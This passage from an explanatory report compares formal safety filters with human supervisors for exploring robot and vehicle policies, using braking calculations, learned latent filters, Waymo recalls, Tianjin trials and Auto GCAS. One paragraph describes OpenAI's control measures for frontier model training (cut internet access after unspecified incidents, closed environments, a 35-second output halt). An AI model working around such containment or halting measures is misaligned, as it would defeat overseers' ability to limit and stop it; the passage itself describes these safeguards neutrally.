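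The expected number of these safety handovers has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. But the limit is proportional to *L*, and each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the *L* that the proof requires. A program that describes an injury to a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels would probably be very long.

The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of time the mentor spends in control this way approaches zero, but it can do so very slowly. With their settings and a discount factor of 0.99, after a million steps the agent still has a 1 per cent chance per step of starting a takeover that lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor would be in control about 70 per cent of the time. After a billion steps, which is more than three years at ten steps a second, the share would still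 be about a quarter.

No computer can run this agent as defined, because its calculations cover infinitely many possible environments. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. They also acknowledge that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any of its mentors has.

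## What each filter misses when the danger is new

An agent like Ebtekar and Cohen's can encounter unfamiliar situations even if it keeps to familiar actions. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 driverless cars because some had run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The collisions were caused by how the software detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*. These cars were not exploring, but any safety filter for an exploring car would depend on the same kind of detection.

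### A chain across the road

The car from the earlier braking examples is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and its barrier function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/12 − 2, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle ahead.

Suppose a thin chain hangs across the road, and the sensors miss it but detect a wall 60 metres beyond it. As the car hits the chain, *h* = 60 − 18.75 − 2, or about 39 metres, so the filter doesn't brake. The calculation is correct for the wall but leaves out the chain. A shield or a simulation check would fail in the same way, because its model doesn't include the chain either.

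If the sensors pick up the chain 12 metres away, *h* immediately becomes −8.75. The car is already outside its safe set, and even with full braking it reaches the chain at 32 km/h.

A person can tell that a chain between two posts blocks the way without having a rule about chains. But a supervisor with a 1.5-second delay has to start reacting about 43 metres away, where a thin chain may be hard to see. Or the supervisor may see the chain but wait for the car to brake, as some of the Volvo drivers did with their obstacle.

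Suppose the road is clear and the policy suddenly steers towards a wall that the sensors register. The filter blocks the command, however strange it is, because it checks only where the command leads. The supervisor is likely to be unprepared for the turn. A formal filter can handle new actions as long as its model covers the surroundings. A person is better than the filter at understanding new surroundings but worse at anticipating new actions. An exploring policy can produce both problems at once, since its unusual actions may take the machine into unusual places.

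### What the guarantee rests on

A formal filter needs a failure set, a model whose error has a known limit, an estimate of the current state and a fallback that always works. If any of these fails to account for a new danger, the filter can miss it.

Engineers have to define the failure set before they know everything the machine will encounter. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That software was not a formal filter, but a shield can have the same gap. A shield whose rule protects people only in crosswalks can follow that rule perfectly and still let the car hit someone elsewhere. A broader rule, such as never touching anything, would protect those people too, but it might also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag.

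The state estimate is a problem whenever something is hidden. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for a robot in an unmapped place where nothing else moves. It allows a movement only if the robot could still brake to a stop inside space its sensors have confirmed to be free. The filter needs no information about unseen obstacles, but the robot has to slow down when it can't see far. With the brakes and margin of the example car, 30 metres of confirmed free road would allow about 66 km/h, and 10 metres only about 35 km/h. The guarantee also fails if the sensors mark occupied space as free, as they would if they missed the chain.

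Braking is a valid fallback only where standing still is safe. If the model doesn't include railway crossings, braking can stop a car on one and put it in a new danger.

### Why exact safe sets stop at about six variables

With 100 grid points per variable, each added variable makes the table for an exact calculation 100 times larger. The practical limit is about six variables, and even simple traffic soon exceeds it.

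A car's position, heading and speed take four variables, which require a table of 100 million entries. A second car adds four more variables and brings the total to 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 40,000 terabytes at four bytes each. Engineers can reduce the eight variables to five by recording only the second car's position and heading relative to the first, plus both speeds. That table fits in 40 gigabytes, but it no longer shows where the edge of the road is. A pedestrian's position and velocity would add another four variables.

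A coarser grid doesn't solve the problem. With 20 points per variable, the eight-variable table shrinks to about 26 billion entries. But on a 100-metre stretch of road the points are then about 5 metres apart, so a pedestrian could stand between two of them.

Engineers therefore approximate, and each method gives something up:

- **A simpler model** leaves out some variables, so the filter can't respond to dangers that depend on them.
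- **A smaller safe set** keeps the guarantee but blocks more harmless actions. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that couldn't find a safe enough gap to merge onto a busy motorway and left by the next exit.
- **Narrower assumptions about other people**, based on how they have behaved so far, let the robot move more freely. They usually cost it the guarantee of safety for all future time.
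- **A neural network** can estimate the safe set for a machine with many variables, but the estimate comes with no guarantee. Statistical guarantees are possible if training and real use draw on the same range of situations, which is the assumption that a new danger breaks.

### How model error uses up the margin

Even when a filter covers the right obstacle, its model of the machine is never exact. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much this error can weaken a control barrier function. The paper's filter requires *h* to keep at least a fraction ρ of its value from one step to the next. For the example car with α = 1 and ten commands a second, ρ is 0.9.

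If the real machine falls short of the model's prediction by at most ε at each step, then

*h*(next) ≥ ρ*h*(now) − ε

After two steps the guaranteed value is ρ²*h*₀ − ρε − ε, where *h*₀ is the starting value. The errors form a geometric series, so after *t* steps

*h*(*t*) ≥ ρᵗ*h*₀ − ε(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

As *t* grows, the right-hand side approaches −ε/(1 − ρ), which is −0.5 when ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. In the car example *h* is in metres, and an error of 0.05 metres per step could come from an obstacle that moves towards the car at half a metre per second while the model treats it as stationary. If the car starts with *h* = 1, *h* is guaranteed to be at least 0.39 after five steps and 0.02 after ten, but the bound falls below zero from the eleventh. To keep the full 2-metre gap, the designer has to build the filter for 2.5 metres.

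A more cautious setting makes this worse. With ρ = 0.99 the filter intervenes earlier, but the long-run floor falls to −5 metres. Once *h* is negative, the filter requires the car to recover only 1 per cent of the shortfall at each step, so the errors build up further. With ρ = 0.5 the floor is only −0.1 metres, but the filter brakes later.

The bound also assumes that the filter can always find a permitted action. At 15 metres per second and *h* = −0.5, the example filter with α = 1 would need braking of 6.2 metres per second squared, but the car can brake at only 6. Designers therefore have to reserve some braking power when they choose *h*.

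A patch of ice can make the error larger than anyone allowed for. If the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance doubles from 18.75 to 37.5 metres. At the edge of the safe set, full braking should hold *h* steady, but on the ice *h* falls by 0.75 metres in a tenth of a second, 15 times the error in the example. The filter can't brake any harder, so the bound no longer applies. In a vehicle trial by Li, Wang and colleagues, a fixed controller with barrier functions hit an obstacle on a corner that the team had kept out of training.

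### Teaching a filter what failure looks like

Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how an action will change a scene. The world model works with a compressed numerical summary of each camera image, called a latent.

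The team recorded 1,300 sequences of the arm. In 1,000 of them it moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled the sweets. They labelled the images that showed a failure and trained a classifier on the labels. They then used almost the same formula as an exact filter, with the classifier's score as the margin to failure and the world model's predictions in place of the equations of motion. They found an approximate solution using reinforcement learning inside the world model.

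Like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, this filter learns from people what counts as failure, but it also predicts failures before they happen. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The classifier alone detected the failure at step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen, while the filter predicted the fall at step 14. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36 to 20 per cent.

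For the real-arm test, the team deliberately trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet. The filter greatly reduced spills without anyone having to define a spill mathematically, though 15 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate.

The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had never learned how they move.

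This flexibility means losing the formal guarantee. Errors in the world model, the classifier and the approximate solution can combine, and the filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. An exact solution isn't feasible because the latent in the simulated block task had 544 numbers, and even a grid with two points for each would need about 10¹⁶⁴ entries.

Gaps in the training data can make such a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on data without any right turns, the filter classified a position as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found the opposite error. Their world model's training data contained no examples of a car entering one of the forbidden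 areas. When they used the model to simulate this, it predicted that the car would jump out of the area to somewhere safe.

### An obstacle lost in the summary

A learned filter can also miss an object that is clearly visible in its camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the images, but the world model's latent representation kept almost no trace of it, because the network had learned to predict movement, not to preserve everything relevant to safety.

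The team tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter using the world model's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116.

The filter's overall error rate hid this weakness. The team had set its threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses recorded unsafe actions to limit how often a filter accepts new ones. The target was 2 per cent. The filter accepted 1.8 per cent of all unsafe actions, but 15.3 per cent of those that were unsafe only because of the block. The guarantee applies to the average error rate when the mix of dangers is similar to the recorded one, so it provides little assurance about a type of danger that was rare in the recordings and none about one that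 was absent.

A separate network trained only on safety labels kept the block in its summary. With the same target, its filter accepted 2.9 per cent of the unsafe actions caused by the block and refused fewer safe actions. The table shows how many safe actions each filter refused as the team lowered the permitted miss rate.

| Unsafe actions the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, using the world model's latent | Safe actions refused, using the separate safety network |
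|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

To reduce misses from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the first filter has to refuse two thirds of all safe actions. Mootz and colleagues attribute this to poor information. If the filter's inputs are almost the same for a safe and an unsafe action, it can refuse the unsafe one only by refusing both. They grouped similar situations and actions. With the world model's latent, at least 96 per cent of safe actions shared a group with an unsafe one, compared with about 45 per cent for the safety network.

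The difference also affected how often the ball reached its goal. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all its runs ended in a collision. The filter with the poorer information cut collisions to 4 per cent but reached only 39 per cent of the goals. With the safety network, the planner again reached 72 per cent, and 7 per cent of runs ended in a collision. These results come from one simulated maze, and the block was part of the training data, so a new object could be even harder to handle.

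### Making filters wary of the unfamiliar

Advocates of formal filters can reply that a filter doesn't have to recognise a new danger if it can detect that the situation is unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict what would happen next and measured how much the predictions differed. Their filter, UNISafe, treats a large difference as a failure to avoid, like a collision.

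The test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The first three columns of results are shares of runs.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with ordinary randomness also counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

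UNISafe allowed a third fewer failures than the simpler filter, but it overrode five times as many actions. The most cautious version prevented slightly more failures, but the arm finished the task less often with it than with no filter. Such caution could hinder an exploring policy even more, because the policy needs to visit unfamiliar situations to learn from them.

Disagreement between networks is also an unreliable warning. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch in the path of a simulated car, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. The networks had all been trained on the same normal driving, so they made similar wrong predictions, and their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

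Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the sensors then measure. If the recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible outcomes and acts on the worst of them. On the slippery patch, the errors rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal also tested it on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

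This method is promising for ice, a worn motor or a delayed camera, which cause small errors before they cause harm. It would not help with the unregistered chain, because the predictions and sensor readings would agree until the car hit it. Cao and Bansal also acknowledge that the filter only reacts to errors and has no formal safety guarantee.

### Preparing people for unusual failures

Human supervisors can also practise for unusual failures. Uber's operators had rehearsed for a pedestrian stepping into the road away from a crosswalk, a danger the software's design had left out. The practice did not help in the Tempe crash, where the NTSB found that the operator's phone had distracted her.

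The evidence that such training works is mixed. Practice speeds up similar takeovers, but more detailed instruction made little visible difference in the Volvo study. The Chinese safety driver's company had warned him that the radar missed low objects, a problem much like the chain, but being startled once taught him more.

This suggests that supervisors need to experience surprises as well as learn a list of known faults. A test team could place different objects on a closed track without warning, then check whether its supervisors also respond to a type of object they haven't seen in training. Otherwise, the team would know only that the supervisors had learned the examples. Even well-trained supervisors would have to stay attentive, because new dangers are the rarest hazards and people miss rare hazards more often than common ones.

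Once somebody has identified the danger, software has a clear advantage, because one update can correct every car. In November 2024 Waymo released software that greatly reduced the likelihood of hitting chains and gates, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. But the filing lists nine collisions with such barriers between late February and mid-December 2024, while the improvements were still under way. An alert person in the car might have prevented some of them.

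## Vehicles trained under human guard, under formal filters and under both

A research group at Tianjin University in China has tested both human supervision and a formal filter on real vehicles. In a trial published in October 2025, a person supervised a policy that started from random settings. In another, published a year later, a control barrier function checked a policy that could already drive a little.

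### A person guards a random policy

In the first trial, *From Learning to Mastery*, the vehicle learned on campus roads, where pedestrians, cyclists and cars passed at random. The supervisor could take control with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The policy received no reward for driving well. When the supervisor took over, the learner gave the supervisor's action a value of +1 and its own rejected action a value of −1, then used these values to estimate how good its actions were in situations where nobody had intervened.

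Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which comes to 2.8 hours, although the paper gives the time as about two hours. For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, the vehicle moved almost at random and the supervisor took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated. At about 50,000 steps the team introduced harder situations with more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and takeovers became more frequent for a while. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could finish the route without help. It later drove a route it had not trained on, which included a busy intersection.

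This trial was a harder test of human supervision than the Twizy's quarter of an hour on an empty road. The jump in takeovers at 50,000 steps also came after the supervisor had watched the policy improve for more than an hour, by which time people tend to relax. But the paper doesn't report the vehicle's speed or the number of collisions and near misses on the real roads. The trial therefore shows that a policy can learn to drive under human supervision, but it provides little evidence of how reliable that supervision was.

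In the same paper's tests in the MetaDrive simulator, the car had about 32 collisions over 50,000 steps of training under human supervision. A person who drove all 50,000 steps without any policy had 23. If that person was typical, most of the collisions reflect how hard it is to drive in the simulator, and the half-trained policy added fairly few.

### A filter guards a policy with some experience

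For the second trial, Li, Wang and colleagues recorded 24 human drives around an obstacle, 12 on each side, and trained a policy to imitate them. The policy then practised by trial and error on two new courses. On one, the team blocked one of the two sides the human drivers had used. The other was a figure of eight around two obstacles, where the vehicle had to leave the first turn in a good position for the second.

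Ten times a second, the policy picked a nearby point for the vehicle to drive towards. A second program worked out the steering and speed using model predictive control, which plans several moves ahead with a model of the vehicle. The filter checked the planned path before the vehicle followed it. To pass, every barrier function had to keep enough of its value at each step, and the path had to end in a state from which a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe. If the path failed, the filter looked for another target, such as a point on a route around the obstacle.

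The policy also learned to need the filter less. A separate network predicted how much correction each action would lead to later:

*P* = (1 − γ) × expected value of (ι₀ + γι₁ + γ²ι₂ + …)

Here ι is 1 at a step where the filter corrects the policy and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how much later corrections count. *P* is 0 if the filter never steps in and 1 if it steps in every time. The prediction is useful because the policy often causes a correction several steps earlier, by choosing a poor speed or position. In simulation, the filter corrected the finished policy on 0.72 per cent of steps, compared with 1.98 per cent without the prediction network and 4.98 per cent without direct training on the corrections.

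On the real vehicle, the filter corrected the finished policy on 0.68 per cent of steps on the course with the blocked side, compared with 4.31 per cent for a policy trained only to imitate people. The team then switched off the barrier filter but kept the path planner. The policy completed all 20 test runs on each practice course and 19 of 20 on a corner it had never seen. A non-learning controller that kept its barrier functions completed 17 of 20 on that corner. The two-run difference could easily be chance, but the non-learning controller's failures show that barrier functions don't make a vehicle safe everywhere.

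In the simulator, training behind the filter still produced some violations. The average cumulative cost was 0.18 for the full method and 2.26 for the version that did not learn from corrections, while a perfect filter would have held both at zero. When a filter is imperfect, the harm depends partly on how often the policy proposes unsafe actions.

| | Human guard, 2025 | Barrier-function guard, 2026 |
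|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Random | Trained on 24 human drives |
| Setting | Campus roads with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles | Courses around obstacles |
| Interventions | Frequent in the first 10,000 steps, none needed by 80,000 | 0.68% of steps after training, on the blocked-side course |
| Speed of the real vehicle | Not reported | Not reported |
| Collisions while the real vehicle trained | Not reported | Not reported |
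| What the guard needed | A clear view, driving skill and working controls | A vehicle model, obstacle positions, a formula for each limit and a backup controller |

These trials can't show which guard is safer. A random policy produces far more dangerous commands than one that has imitated a human driver, and a campus road has hazards that an obstacle course doesn't. The interventions also aren't comparable, since a person who takes over may drive for several seconds, while the filter checks each command separately. A fair comparison would test both guards with the same starting network, on the same course and at the same speed, and record every collision and near miss.

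### A random policy behind a filter

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, used a filter to guard a policy that began with random settings, a combination missing from the Tianjin trials. Their racing car, one tenth the size of a Formula 1 car, drove at a constant 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h), and the policy chose only the steering angle.

With the speed fixed, only two position variables and one heading variable describe the car, few enough to compute the safe set on a grid. The team divided each metre of track into 40 cells in both directions and the heading into 41 angles, which gives 65,600 states per square metre. A program then repeatedly removed states from which none of nine steering angles led to a remaining state, much as in the shield computation.

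During training, the filter predicted where each steering command would take the car. If the predicted state was outside the safe set, the filter steered towards the centre of the track instead, and the learner lost one point. This penalty was the learner's only reward signal.

At first almost every command was unsafe. After about 400 steps the filter corrected the commands much less, and training ended after about 800 steps, or two laps and roughly 80 seconds of driving. The whole session took ten minutes because the car stopped every 20 steps to update its network. The car didn't crash during training. With the filter removed, the trained policy then drove a lap in 32.5 seconds. A policy trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator took 35.5 seconds and swerved more.

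A person might have struggled to guard this car despite its low speed. If a supervisor took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would travel three metres, more than five times its length. The filter avoided that delay, but it needed a complete map of the track and an estimate of the car's position on it. Its model also didn't account for sliding tyres, and nothing else moved on the track. Evans and colleagues note that faster racing would require the method to handle speed, acceleration and more of the car's dynamics. Each of these would add variables to the grid.

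### Dividing the work

People who favour a division of labour would give each guard the dangers it handles best. The filter would deal with dangers that develop within a second or two and engineers can describe in advance, such as a wall ahead. A person would decide what counts as failure, choose the road and the speed limit, and stop the run if something looked wrong.

The Tianjin trials and the Twizy trial already divided some of the work between people and automatic safeguards. People supplied the demonstrations and laid out the courses for the filtered vehicle, and an automatic speed limit helped the Twizy's driver. A full division would also relieve the person of responsibility for catching a sudden bad command.

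The design that Hobbs and colleagues call a latched filter fits this arrangement. Its backup controller, once engaged, stays in control until a release condition is met, and that condition can be a person's decision after examining the problem. The person can take ten minutes to decide, provided the vehicle is standing somewhere safe. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the immediate danger has passed.

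Latching after every correction would make early training impossible, since the racing car's filter intervened at nearly every step. A team could let the filter make ordinary corrections by itself and latch only when the vehicle came closer to an obstacle than the filter had predicted. Such a prediction error would be evidence of a fault in the filter rather than in the policy.

Language-model training has a parallel to the human supervisor's part of the work. OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training after a series of incidents, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described keeping models in closed environments during research. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and OpenAI's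 *Control Room* adds that output stops if that system goes down. These measures limit where a model can act and how long it can continue, but they don't check each action before it happens. On a road, 35 seconds would be far too slow to replace a filter, because a car at 54 km/h travels more than 500 metres in that time.

### When the filter overrides the person

In some fighter jets the roles are reversed, and a filter guards against a human pilot's mistakes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the unconscious F-16 student in 2016. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the mapped terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre.

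The 2016 rescue shows why the system has to act as well as warn. A cockpit warning sounded at about 11,000 feet, but both the warning and the instructor's radio calls depended on the student to respond. Auto GCAS took control at about the time of the third call.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In tests that ended in 2010, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If real emergencies resemble the tests, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560, by the rule of three used earlier for human supervisors. Few supervisors of an exploring policy could build up a comparable record.

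Its designers nevertheless put preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to acceptance. One pilot expected pilots to switch the system off after a single false pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided to count a recovery as a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment when it could still prevent a crash. The system therefore acts only after an alert pilot would have acted. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off.

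The ground is an unusually easy danger for a filter to handle, because it stays in place, the air force has maps of it, and one simple manoeuvre usually avoids it. A car in traffic has none of these advantages, but the same arrangement can work for cars on a closed track. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person tried to race a car around an oval while a barrier-type filter corrected the commands. The filter slowed the car before the bends and kept it on the track throughout. On one bend the driver steered too little, and a simulation of the driver's uncorrected commands ended off the track. That simulation probably exaggerates the filter's benefit, because a driver who felt the car running wide would have steered differently.

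The pilot's off switch isn't well suited to an exploring policy. With Auto GCAS off, a trained pilot is still flying the jet, but with an exploring vehicle's filter off, a half-trained network is in control. The same problem arises if the filter turns itself off after a fault. Auto GCAS does this when a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. A filter guarding a learner should instead stop the vehicle, using brakes that don't depend on the failed part.

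A vehicle with both guards also needs a rule for when they disagree. Uber's engineers switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking partly because the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. One possible rule lets the person always brake to a stop, while the filter checks the person's steering as well as the policy's. This rule would have helped the Uber operator who swerved into a parked car, if the sensors had detected the car. But it could block a necessary swerve if the filter wrongly classified the space as occupied.

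### Who notices when the filter's model is wrong?

When a person and a formal filter share the supervision, it is hard for the person to catch fast dangers that the filter misses, because a good filter lets the policy go closer to an obstacle than a person could safely allow.

The earlier braking example makes this precise. The car travels at *v* = 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and *h* is the distance left over after full braking and the 2-metre margin. With the barrier condition used earlier, the car may hold its speed until *h* falls to *v*/α. After that, a working filter makes it brake. A supervisor with a delay of τ seconds has to begin reacting before *h* falls below *v*τ. If the filter fails and the car doesn't slow down, the time the supervisor has to notice this is

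(*v*/α − *v*τ) / *v* = 1/α − τ

The speed cancels out, so slowing the car doesn't change the result. The table uses a delay of 1.5 seconds.

| α | Distance at which a working filter begins to brake | Time to notice that it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 m | None; the supervisor is already 1 s too late |
| 1 | 36 m | None; the supervisor is already 0.5 s too late |
| 0.5 | 51 m | 0.5 s |
| 0.25 | 81 m | 2.5 s |

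Even half a second is optimistic, because the braking starts gently and it is hard to feel when it hasn't started. A person can back up the filter only if it brakes very early, and then the policy learns little about driving near obstacles. If the filter allows close approaches, the supervisor has to spot the danger independently and take over without waiting to see whether the filter responds.

A program can find some errors in the model by comparing predictions with measurements, as Cao and Bansal's filter does. If *h* falls short of its predicted value by more than the designers allowed for, the program can stop the vehicle and call someone. This comparison would not reveal an obstacle the sensors had missed, such as the unregistered chain.

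A low number of corrections can similarly mean either that the policy drives well or that the filter is failing to detect danger. A sudden rise in corrections after an update, however, is good evidence that the policy has got worse, and a person can investigate it between runs.

A person deals with missed obstacles better before the run than during it. Someone who walks the course can take as long as they need to spot a chain across the road and remove it or add it to the map. This is a strong argument for having people limit the environment on a closed course. But on a public road, the inspection may be out of date by the time the car arrives, so the team needs a low speed or a supervisor who keeps watching, and probably both.

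### Does a working filter make the supervisor less attentive?

A filter that stops most dangerous actions also removes most of the events that keep a supervisor alert. The supervisor could then enter Koopman and Osyk's valley of degraded supervision even while the policy is still poor.

In the earlier invented example, a vehicle makes 10 dangerous errors an hour and an alert supervisor misses 0.1 per cent of them, or one every 100 hours. If the team adds a filter that stops 99 per cent of the errors, one reaches the supervisor every 10 hours. If the supervisor then relaxes and misses 20 per cent of those, one gets through every 50 hours, twice as often as without the filter. In general, a filter that misses a share *q* of errors improves safety only if the share the supervisor misses grows by a factor of less than 1/*q*, which is 100 here.

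In the experiments on rare hazards, the missed share little more than doubled, which suggests a much smaller decline. If the same pattern continued until errors were 100 times rarer, the missed share would grow about fourfold, to 0.4 per cent, and one error would get through every 2,500 hours. The filter would then be a large improvement. But unlike the participants, a supervisor behind a filter may have nothing to do for hours, and the errors that pass the filter are likely to be unusual ones, which may be harder for people to recognise.

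Less reassuringly, some of the Volvo drivers saw an obstacle but waited for the car to avoid it, and people who shared a monitoring task each found fewer failures. A supervisor who believes that the filter will act has both reasons to wait, because they trust the system to respond and share the monitoring with it.

Auto GCAS probably avoids much of this problem because the pilot still flies the aircraft and the system acts too late to be used as an everyday aid. A safety driver behind a filter only watches, so the air force's good results don't show that such a driver would stay alert.

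A test team could measure the effect directly on a closed track with soft obstacles. It could hide an occasional obstacle from the filter without telling the supervisor, and compare how often supervisors stop the vehicle with and without the filter running. Neither the Tianjin trials nor the racing-car trial did this.
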